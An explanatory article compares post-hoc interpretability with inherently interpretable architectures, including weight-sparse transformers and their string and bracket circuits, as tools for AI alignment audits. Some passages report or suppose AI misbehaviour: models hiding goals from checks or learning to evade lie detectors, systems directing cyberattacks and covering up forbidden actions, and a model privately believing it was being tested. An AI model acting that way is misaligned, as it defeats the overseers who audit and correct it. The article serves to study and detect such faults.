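# Inherently interpretable architectures as a complement to post-hoc interpretability for alignment

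## Post-hoc interpretability and interpretability by design

Interpretability is the study of how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows to get from a question to an answer. In post-hoc interpretability, researchers try to work out those steps after training. In interpretability by design, they restrict the form of the system before training so that people can read the parts that compute the output.

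Both approaches are relevant to AI alignment. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Checking alignment would require showing that the system behaves well for reasons that will still hold in untested situations, including those in which it could behave badly unobserved.

### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. A neuron is a small unit of the calculation that multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero.

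Most language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list then runs through all the layers of the network as the token's residual stream, and each layer changes it only by adding something. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for one layer as

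h(new) = h(old) + a + f

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention heads and f is the output of a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to every position up to that point, then copies over a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The feed-forward block contains the neurons and treats each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

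Transformer layers pass results to one another only through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the layers have neurons. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

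### Superposition

Neurons in language models rarely seem to stand for just one thing, which makes the networks harder to read. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as "this is a date". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that when there are more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per feature. The network can still represent each feature as a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons.

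In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a very small network. The network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and they varied how often the features were present. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

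The directions in a pentagon are not at right angles, so activating one feature looks like slightly activating others. Superposition causes this interference, which stays low when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and the nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise. Larger networks have far more room for superposition, because a space of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

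It is not yet known how much of this carries over to large models. In their November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature. If polysemantic neurons can arise this way, an architecture that removes the need to pack features together will not necessarily have readable neurons.

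### Post-hoc tools and their errors

Any explanation of a network should be judged by its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the computation that produced the output. An unfaithful explanation may sound plausible and even predict the output most of the time. The main post-hoc tools fall short of faithfulness in different ways.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Its first hidden unit holds i + j, its second holds i + j + k and its third holds k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output.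 A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, even though deleting that unit would never change the output.

Trained networks also carry information they do not use. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), models encoded linguistic properties incidentally, and lower-capacity models did this less. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes studies that altered the probed information to see how the network's behaviour changed. One study concluded that probes can find features the network uses, and another concluded that they do not always find such features. A successful probe is therefore a reason to test whether the network uses the information.

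Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by its influence on the output. Some methods perturb the input and others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with these methods. A gradient gives only a first-order approximation of influence, which is sometimes poor. Some gradient-based methods produced scores that did not depend on the model at all. An adversary can also train a model so that its attribution map shows whatever they choose. Even a correct map would leave out everything that happens between input and output.

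Ablation replaces a unit's activity with zero or an average value to see what depends on it. Because it intervenes on the network, it can test whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Patching is a related method that takes the replacement from a run on another input. For example, one might insert activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This identifies the parts that carry the difference between the two prompts, but not those that carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Ablation can also put the network into a state that never arose in training, and the damage itself can then cause odd behaviour. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the ablated unit, which makes an important unit look unimportant.

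Circuit finding uses many such interventions to isolate a circuit, a subset of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. A textbook example is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". One head records, at "urs", that the preceding token was "D". When "D" appears again, the other head uses this record to raise the probability that "urs" comes next.

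Researchers commonly grade circuits on how closely they approximate the whole network's behaviour, whether they contain unnecessary parts and whether they leave out necessary ones. The first criterion is usually called faithfulness too, but it is weaker than matching the network's computation, since two different computations can give the same outputs. Even this weaker property is hard to achieve. According to Sharkey and colleagues, circuits can match a network's average performance on a task while matching it badly on individual inputs, and the scores depend on how researchers carry out the ablation.

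Sparse autoencoders are the main response to superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The d's are the dictionary directions, which far outnumber the dimensions of x. The z's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the z's. Researchers then label each direction by examining the texts that activate it.

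One error is the information lost in reconstruction. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million directions, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The other error is harder to notice, because the wrong dictionary can still produce a good reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some features were common and others rare, as in practice, all four autoencoder designs reached about 71% of explained variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were the most frequent ones. The data were built to follow the superposition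 hypothesis, so real activations could well be harder.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which key parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These partly random versions scored about as well on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features looked and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Some autoencoder features may still be real, but nobody can identify them from these scores.

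### The causal-path test

All these tools produce an explanation that is separate from the network, and somebody then has to show that the two agree. The aim of an inherently interpretable architecture is to close that gap. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, define the category by a causal test: the readable components must lie on the path that computes the output, such that changing them directly changes the output. (They write "intrinsic" where others write "inherent".)

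A linear model passes this test. For example, a model might predict the price of a flat as 50,000, plus 2,000 for each square metre, minus 1,000 for each year of age. Anyone can read these three numbers, and they specify the whole computation. Changing 2,000 to 3,000 would change every prediction.

A network computes its output from its own activations, while a sparse autoencoder attached after training works on a copy, so the autoencoder's features are not on the path that produces the output. Relabeling those features or deleting the whole dictionary would leave the network's answers unchanged. Researchers can change what the model writes by adding a dictionary direction to the residual stream, but this alters the network's own activations, and the autoencoder only supplies the direction. Permanently routing the activations through the autoencoder does put its features on the path, but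 the result is a different model and, judging by the GPT-4 experiment, a weaker one.

A concept layer with a side channel is hard to classify. For example, a model might assess loan applications by first estimating named concepts c, such as "stable income", and then computing its decision from c and some unlabelled activations z. Editing a concept can change the decision, so the concepts are part of the computation, but so is z, and nobody knows what z contains. Gao and colleagues count such designs as intrinsic, while granting that they give up some fidelity to gain capability. That seems generous, because a model with this architecture could learn to rely almost entirely on z and still qualify. It is more useful to ask how much of the output depends on c, and answering that requires measuring the trained model.

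The parts on the path must also be readable. Every active neuron in a dense model is on the path, but the model is not interpretable because people cannot read its neurons. Researchers can determine by intervention whether a part affects the output, but they have no accepted measure of readability. Existing evaluations mostly use proxies such as sparsity, and Gao and colleagues warn that a sparse model's features may still be polysemantic.

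Their survey sorts designs for language models by five principles, which overlap in practice:

- Functional transparency: build the model from operations with a clear mathematical meaning, such as a sum of one curve per input.
- Concept alignment: make internal variables correspond to concepts that people understand, as in a concept bottleneck.
- Representational decomposability: keep different factors in separate parts of the activation space, so that someone can change one without disturbing the rest.
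- Explicit modularisation: divide the work among distinct modules, with a router that selects which ones run.
- Latent sparsity induction: train an otherwise standard network under pressure to use few weights or activations, so that small circuits form by themselves.

Barez and colleagues make a broader distinction that cuts across this list. Some designs impose semantic constraints, where people fix the concepts in advance. Others impose structural constraints, such as sparsity, and let the model find its own features. A fixed list of concepts suits a developer who knows what to look for, but it omits failures that nobody foresaw. Under a structural constraint, the model can learn features related to such failures, but someone must still work out what the features mean.

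### Symbolic systems

Even a constrained neural network gets its weights from training, and its parts are numbers whose meaning comes from labels in the training data or from later study. A symbolic system is a program made of explicit rules, logic, search or data structures. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, had a component for explaining its decisions, and Barez and colleagues observe that rule-based systems of this kind can show the actual rule they executed. In a rule of the form "if A and B, then conclude C", the text a person reads is also the instruction the machine runs, so the rule is automatically on the causal path. A programmer can correct a mistake by rewriting the faulty rule, whereas the developer of a network would usually retrain it or search for the right activations to alter.

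Some designs are near the border between the two approaches. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn a separate curve for each connection, and people can plot every curve. In some cases, they can also prune a trained network and replace the remaining curves with formulas, reducing the network to a short mathematical expression. Gao and colleagues cite a critical assessment that found these networks slow, unstable to train and worse than standard ones as the model or its input grows. Symbolic systems were limited for most of their history because people had to write the rules by hand.

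## Why alignment might need both approaches

Researchers disagree about how to divide their effort between post-hoc interpretability and inherently interpretable architectures. Some would replace opaque models with interpretable ones, at least where mistakes could do serious harm. Others prioritize studying existing models because those are the ones people use. A middle position is that each approach can catch the other's errors.

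### Replacing opaque models

The best-known argument for replacing black-box models with interpretable ones predates today's large language models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is about models that courts, hospitals and lenders use. Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the original. If it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the original on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and users cannot tell which.

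A second model may work differently from the original even if it predicts the original's outputs well. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin also reports that three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs.

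Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, but the evidence comes mostly from structured data with meaningful columns such as age, which raw text lacks. The argument about faithfulness applies only partly to language models, because it concerns second models that imitate a network's outputs, whereas ablation and patching intervene on the network itself. An explanation can also be true but incomplete. For example, "This model never uses the applicant's postcode" could be exactly true while leaving out everything else the model does.

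Guide Labs, a company that builds inherently interpretable language models, argues for replacing post-hoc interpretability today. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, its co-founder Adebayo (2024) compares post-hoc interpretability to reading tea leaves. One of his examples is an experiment that randomised the last layer of an image classifier, so that part of the model no longer worked. Fifteen feature attribution methods still produced plausible pictures. He thinks the problem is that post-hoc tools rely on the model organising its knowledge in a certain way, which ordinary training does nothing to bring about.

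In a March 2026 revision of the essay, Adebayo offers Steerling-8B as the alternative. Users can split each prediction of this 8-billion-parameter language model into contributions from named concepts, concepts the model learned on its own, and a residual. Guide Labs reports that it performs comparably to models trained on 1.5 to 7 times more data. However, Adebayo accepts that a post-hoc tool can be reliable if developers shape training to produce the structure the tool is designed to detect, which is an argument for using both approaches.

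### Studying existing models first

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a race between interpretability and AI capability. He thought extremely powerful systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He wanted a kind of MRI scan for AI that would examine a finished model for signs of deception, power-seeking and other faults. He bet that this would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He recommended more interpretability research, transparency rules and export controls on chips, but not a change in how companies design their models.

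*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may soon learn less from models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including by directing cyberattacks at real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why those particular models misbehaved, and they cannot find out by studying a better-designed successor.

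Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A researcher who works on sparse circuits disagreed in a reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that the search for full understanding was still making progress and that such understanding makes it much easier to work out what is happening inside a model.

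### What each approach offers the other

The survey by Gao and colleagues recommends combining the two approaches. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from an OpenAI team led by a different Gao, also recommends this. The team trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero, and called this "a promising complement to post-hoc analysis of dense networks" in a forum post with the same title. Some of the arguments for combining the approaches are stronger than others.

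Building interpretable structure into a model removes one source of error in finding circuits. In a dense model, researchers often first translate activations into cleaner units, such as sparse autoencoder features, and then trace the connections between them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues warn that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the chosen units instead of the model's own mechanism. If the model's own units are readable, researchers can skip the translation. They still have to delete everything outside the circuit and describe what remains in words, and either step can introduce errors.

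Post-hoc tools can then test whether the labels on the built-in parts are accurate. If a model has a unit labelled "the user is a child", researchers could patch in the unit's value from a conversation with an adult and see whether the answer changes as expected. They could also search for texts by adults that activate the unit, such as messages from teachers. These tests matter because a label can be accurate on a narrow task but wrong elsewhere. When the OpenAI team checked the units of one manually interpreted circuit against the full training data, only some kept a single meaning.

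Readable models also provide known cases for testing post-hoc tools, and these are more realistic than the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used. Researchers can work out a mechanism by hand, run the tool and measure how much of the mechanism it recovers. However, people read sparse networks with the help of ablation and patching, so an error in those methods could affect both the hand-derived mechanism and the tool under test. An explicit program would avoid this problem. A tool might also succeed on a sparse network but fail on a dense one, where superposition makes the job harder. Failure on the readable model is therefore more informative than success, because a tool that fails there is unlikely to work on a dense network.

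Finally, simpler units should be easier for AI systems to describe. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he suspects that even small models contain a billion concepts or more. People cannot label that many by hand, so researchers use AI systems to write the descriptions, a practice called automated interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a similar attempt to explain weights one at a time. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the researchers' checks, a far larger share than in the dense comparison models, and the zeros needed no explanation. But even a million correct descriptions of weights would not explain the model's goals. Gao and colleagues likewise complain that the detailed results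 of post-hoc interventions are hard to combine into a picture of the model's overall behaviour.

### How much a second check adds

Using both approaches gives an auditor two chances to notice a problem, but the second chance helps less if the two checks tend to fail on the same models. As a hypothetical example, suppose that among models with a hidden goal, an auditor misses the goal in 30% when reading the model's built-in structure and in 40% when using a post-hoc tool. If the errors are independent, both checks miss the goal in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of these models.

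If the errors are correlated, the figure is higher. For two checks with miss rates a and b, the share that both miss is

P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In this example, that comes to 0.12 + 0.224ρ.

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Hidden goals that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.8 (the highest possible here) | 30% |

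In the last row, the post-hoc tool misses every goal that the structural check misses, so it detects no additional goals. A second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of sound models, independently of the other, an auditor who investigates every flag will investigate almost 10% of the sound models.

The two approaches' failures are likely to be somewhat correlated. Both checks usually rely on the same test inputs, so neither will reveal a goal that affects the model only in situations the auditor did not think of. Both also depend on human concepts, so an auditor could overlook an unfamiliar goal with either one. If researchers used a post-hoc tool to label the built-in parts, the labels contain the tool's mistakes. Training can add to the problem, because a model that learned to hide a goal from one check might hide it from a similar one. In its research agenda *Interpretability*,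 the UK's AI Security Institute asks how much less effective lie detectors become when developers train models against them, even by accident.

It therefore makes sense to choose checks that work in different ways. Google DeepMind's team values interpretability partly because its errors should not coincide with those of other safety methods, such as behavioural testing. By this reasoning, an auditor with a good post-hoc tool might gain more from a well-designed behavioural test than from a second tool that examines the model's internals. The AI Security Institute lists related open questions, including whether several detectors together can outperform a single probe and whether it helps to combine activation monitoring with questioning the model. A readable architecture is useful as a second check to the extent that it fails on different models than post-hoc tools do, and nobody has yet measured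 that.

### Whether findings transfer to deployed models

The main objection is that leading developers will not deploy readable models. The OpenAI team largely concedes this for its own design, calling weight-sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and unlikely ever to match the best models. Steerling-8B is some evidence that other designs can do better, but it is far smaller than the largest current models, which have trillions of parameters. If the objection is right, removing approximation error and checking labels will help only with models that nobody uses for the most demanding work. Readable models would then matter mainly for what researchers can learn from them about dense models, unless coding agents can make explicit programs competitive.

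There is a little evidence that such lessons transfer. The OpenAI researchers studied how a small sparse model trained on Python code predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. They found that it averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. A longer list dilutes the average, so they predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The full sparse model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. However, this was one simple behaviour in small models, and two different mechanisms can share a weakness. The team has also trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and a dense one, but those results are preliminary.

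Other researchers think ordinary networks are already fairly readable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward blocks describe its activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Cammarata makes a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, though he cautions that the exact share depends on what counts as "one job". In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. If these newer findings hold up, developers may not need special architectures to get readable units.

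Cammarata's work also contains some of the best evidence that architecture affects interpretability. In the original version of InceptionV1, an image classifier, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, which were designed to help deep networks learn, and kept the model size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. This makes the objection less serious, because developers could accept changes that improve interpretability without reducing performance, even if they would never accept a network made mostly of zeros. It is still unknown whether similar changes exist for the largest language models.

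Developers might also build more readable models if their customers or insurers demanded it. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue this in *Interpretability as Alignment*, and want interpretability to be a design requirement instead of something researchers attempt after training. They call for separate modules that an auditor can inspect one at a time, sparse connections, a limit on how many features each unit may carry, and parts that engineers can edit without disturbing the rest. They also want models to keep tamper-proof records of their internal states and of where their representations came from. Certifiers could then repeat standard interventions on each new version of a model, and insurers could examine the circuits that matter most for safety.

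The proposal addresses the incentive problem, but Sengupta and colleagues do not build a model that meets their requirements. They accept that the constraints would make models somewhat less capable and that the tools and trained staff do not yet exist on the scale required. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing explanation does not hold up under scrutiny. This would be especially dangerous in certification, because a model could be certified as safe on the basis of such an explanation. In 2025, Amodei opposed making interpretability tests compulsory because it was not clear what a law should require. A design standard faces the same difficulty until people agree on how to measure readability.

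### Finding one fault and ruling out all faults

Both approaches are much better suited to finding a specific fault than to showing that a model has none. Google DeepMind's team describes its goal as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model inserts a security hole into monitoring software, investigators can compare two explanations, scheming and confusion, and a few well-chosen experiments may show which is right. The team considers interpretability weak at giving complete or precise accounts, so it avoids plans that depend on proving a model aligned.

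Post-hoc tools have had some success at this narrower task. In an exercise Amodei describes, one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several others identified it, some using interpretability tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given additional training. They also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model appeared to hide it instead.

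In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a truthful description, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods. Using more than one tool lets an auditor treat an unreliable description as a lead and then look for evidence that confirms or refutes it.

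A clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden goal, and that the two checks in the earlier example never raise false alarms. If a model passes both, the chance that it has a hidden goal falls to about 1.3% if the checks' errors are independent, and 3.2% if they are as correlated as possible. Either result would be valuable, but the calculation requires the miss rates, which researchers can measure only on models with known faults, mostly ones they planted themselves. A goal that developed naturally in training, or one that a capable model was hiding, could be much harder to find than a planted one.

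To show that no fault exists, an auditor would need an account of every part that can affect the output, valid for every situation the system might meet. A readable architecture has an advantage in principle, because its design can supply a full list of those parts, but the list is only useful if the auditor can read all of it. Steerling-8B's residual, like the side channel in the loan example, could contain a problem even if the concepts showed none. Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest have no unreadable part, so anyone who reads them can confirm that race is not an input. The predictions may still differ between racial groups, because age and criminal history are correlated with race.

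## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

A network is easier to understand if each part connects to only a few others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built transformers on this principle in 2025. Their models closely follow GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, except that training forces almost every weight to be exactly zero. A neuron in a weight-sparse transformer reads from and writes to only a few dimensions, or channels, of the residual stream, whereas a neuron in a dense transformer reads from and writes to all of them.

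### Training with a limited number of connections

The models learn to predict the next token of Python code, which the team generated with earlier OpenAI models. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run the model on a batch of code and compute how the loss depends on every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. Update all the weights with AdamW, a standard optimiser that sets the size of each weight's step from running averages of its past gradients.
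3. In each weight matrix, keep the k entries with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero.

The second part also updates the zeros, so a missing connection can come back, but only if its latest update alone puts it among the k largest entries.

The model starts dense. Over the first half of training, k shrinks steadily to its target, which in the sparsest models leaves about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, and the rule also covers biases and token embeddings.

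The model restricts its activations less than its weights, keeping the quarter with the largest magnitudes at several points in each layer and zeroing the rest. The team found that adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helps, but that too much reduces capability more than it improves interpretability.

One component stays dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which the model uses to adjust its final predictions according to the latest token. People can read this table directly, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

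### Why few connections discourage superposition

In a dense model, spreading a concept over many channels requires no extra weights, because every neuron already has a weight for every channel. When only a limited number of weights can be nonzero, spreading a concept uses up more of them. Suppose five neurons depend on whether the current token is inside a string. They need five weights to read this information from a single channel, but fifty if it is spread over ten channels. Those channels would also carry other concepts, and cancelling the resulting interference could take still more weights. Training therefore favours giving each concept its own channel and using no more neurons than the concept requires.

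The limit also lets the team widen a model by adding channels and neurons while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. Concepts then have more room and are less likely to share neurons or channels.

In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts are still spread across several units that also do other jobs, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest this may be because a little superposition within small groups of units is efficient, or because the models are too narrow. Their models have thousands of channels, whereas large sparse autoencoders have millions of directions.

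### Extracting a circuit

Even the sparsest of these models has about a million nonzero weights, so the team studied one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which a piece of Python code has two candidate next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

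For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit, a set of nodes and edges, that could do the task without the rest of the network. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel (one of the numbers that an attention head computes for each token), or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

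The pruning algorithm attaches an on/off switch to every node. It replaces the node's activation x with

σ(τ)·x + (1 − σ(τ))·m

where m is the node's average activation over the training data, τ is a number that the algorithm learns, and σ(τ) is 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise. A node that is switched off therefore stays at its average value, which is mean ablation. The switches have the same settings for every prompt and every token. The algorithm adjusts the τ's to minimise

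task loss + λ × (number of nodes switched on)

where λ sets the price of each node. Gradient descent cannot work directly on an on/off switch, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. When computing gradients, the algorithm therefore substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. Finally, it adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The results depend heavily on settings such as λ, so the team made 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task to tune them.

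Patching between paired prompts produced better scores, but it misses whatever the prompts share. In a set-or-string pair, both prompts contain the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the network that copies it.

A model's interpretability score is the geometric mean, over the 20 tasks, of the number of edges in its circuits. This is only a proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may not understand a circuit just because it is compact, so they worked through a few circuits by hand.

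### How width and sparsity affect circuit size

The team compared a sparse model with a dense model of equal pretraining loss, so that the sparse model could not get smaller circuits just by being worse at predicting code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. They were also necessary for the tasks, since performance dropped severely when the team ablated only the circuit.

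*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced this comparison with models trained on simple English stories. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. Drori also found that pruned circuits can misrepresent how the full model does a task.

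Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed total size shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. The experiments covered models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of totals from roughly ten million to a billion. Width helps because it allows more wiring patterns. Specifying which of N weights are nonzero takes about L log N bits, where L is the number of nonzero weights, so a larger N makes the model more expressive even if L is fixed. Each neuron in the wider model also has fewer connections to interpret.

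Longer training, by contrast, lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. The team also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still called this a challenge.

### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model uses it to choose between `")` and `')` after reading text such as `print("Circuit sparsity`.

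- **At `print`**, the circuit has nothing to detect.
- **At `("`**, which is a single token, the embedding uses one residual channel for double quotation marks and another for single ones. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block read these channels and write to two others. Channel 985 becomes positive after either kind of opening mark, so it shows where a string begins. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it shows which kind of string it is.
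- **At `Circuit`**, an attention head in layer 10 compares the current token's query with a key from each earlier token. The query is practically constant, and the key comes from channel 985, so most of the attention goes to `("`. The head copies the value of channel 460 from there and writes it to channel 83, which becomes positive.
- **At `sparsity`**, the head does the same thing again. The positive value in channel 83 raises the probability of `")`.

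If the string had opened with `('`, channel 985 would have been the same, but channels 460 and 83 would have been negative, which favours `')`.

Attention can pick out one token in this way because it exponentiates its scores before turning them into shares. For example, if the opening mark scored 6 and nine other tokens scored 0, the opening mark would receive e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of the attention.

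The circuit determines which mark closes the string but not when the string ends, because the task only compares the two closing tokens. Its main components (two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 could matter for other behaviours. Still, 41 is few enough that Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit by reading the weights, without any examples of the task.

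*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests how many weights can be interpreted individually. For each weight, a language model wrote a short Python function to predict the contexts in which deleting the weight would change the model's predictions. The weight passed if restoring it only in those contexts undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. In the OpenAI team's model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most of the functions just checked for particular tokens. They could not express conditions such as "inside an open string", so 15% may be an underestimate. However, the functions describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

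### How a sparse model counts brackets

In the bracket task, the model must close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. Gao and colleagues describe three steps:

1. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 adds these up to form an "open bracket" signal.
2. The head's query is close to zero, so it gives all earlier tokens equal weight. It therefore averages the signal over the whole text so far, and writes the result to channel 1249 as a measure of nesting depth.
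3. A head in layer 4 turns this measure into a yes-or-no answer. The head has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs attention when no token scores highly. If the depth measure is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. If it is high, the head writes a signal that favours `]]`.

With b open brackets among n tokens, the depth measure is proportional to b/n. In a text of 10 tokens, a flat list gives 1/10 and a nested list gives 2/10, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But a nested list in a text of 20 tokens gives 2/20 = 1/10, the same as the flat list in the shorter text.

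The team used this dilution to predict that the sparse model would fail on long nested lists, a failure it shared with dense models of similar ability. As they lengthened the lists to dozens of elements, the full sparse model's errors increased as the value in channel 1249 declined. The formula also implies that extra brackets elsewhere in the text should make a flat list look nested. When the team put a comment containing an unmatched `[` above a flat list, the sparse model closed the list with `]]`.

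These predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's low task loss, because they concern inputs that were not used for pruning. But the circuit needed some manual simplification. An attention layer after the first averaging head also writes to channel 1249, apparently to amplify it. The team removed this layer's contribution and scaled up the first head's output to compensate. They checked that the two outputs were nearly redundant, but warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

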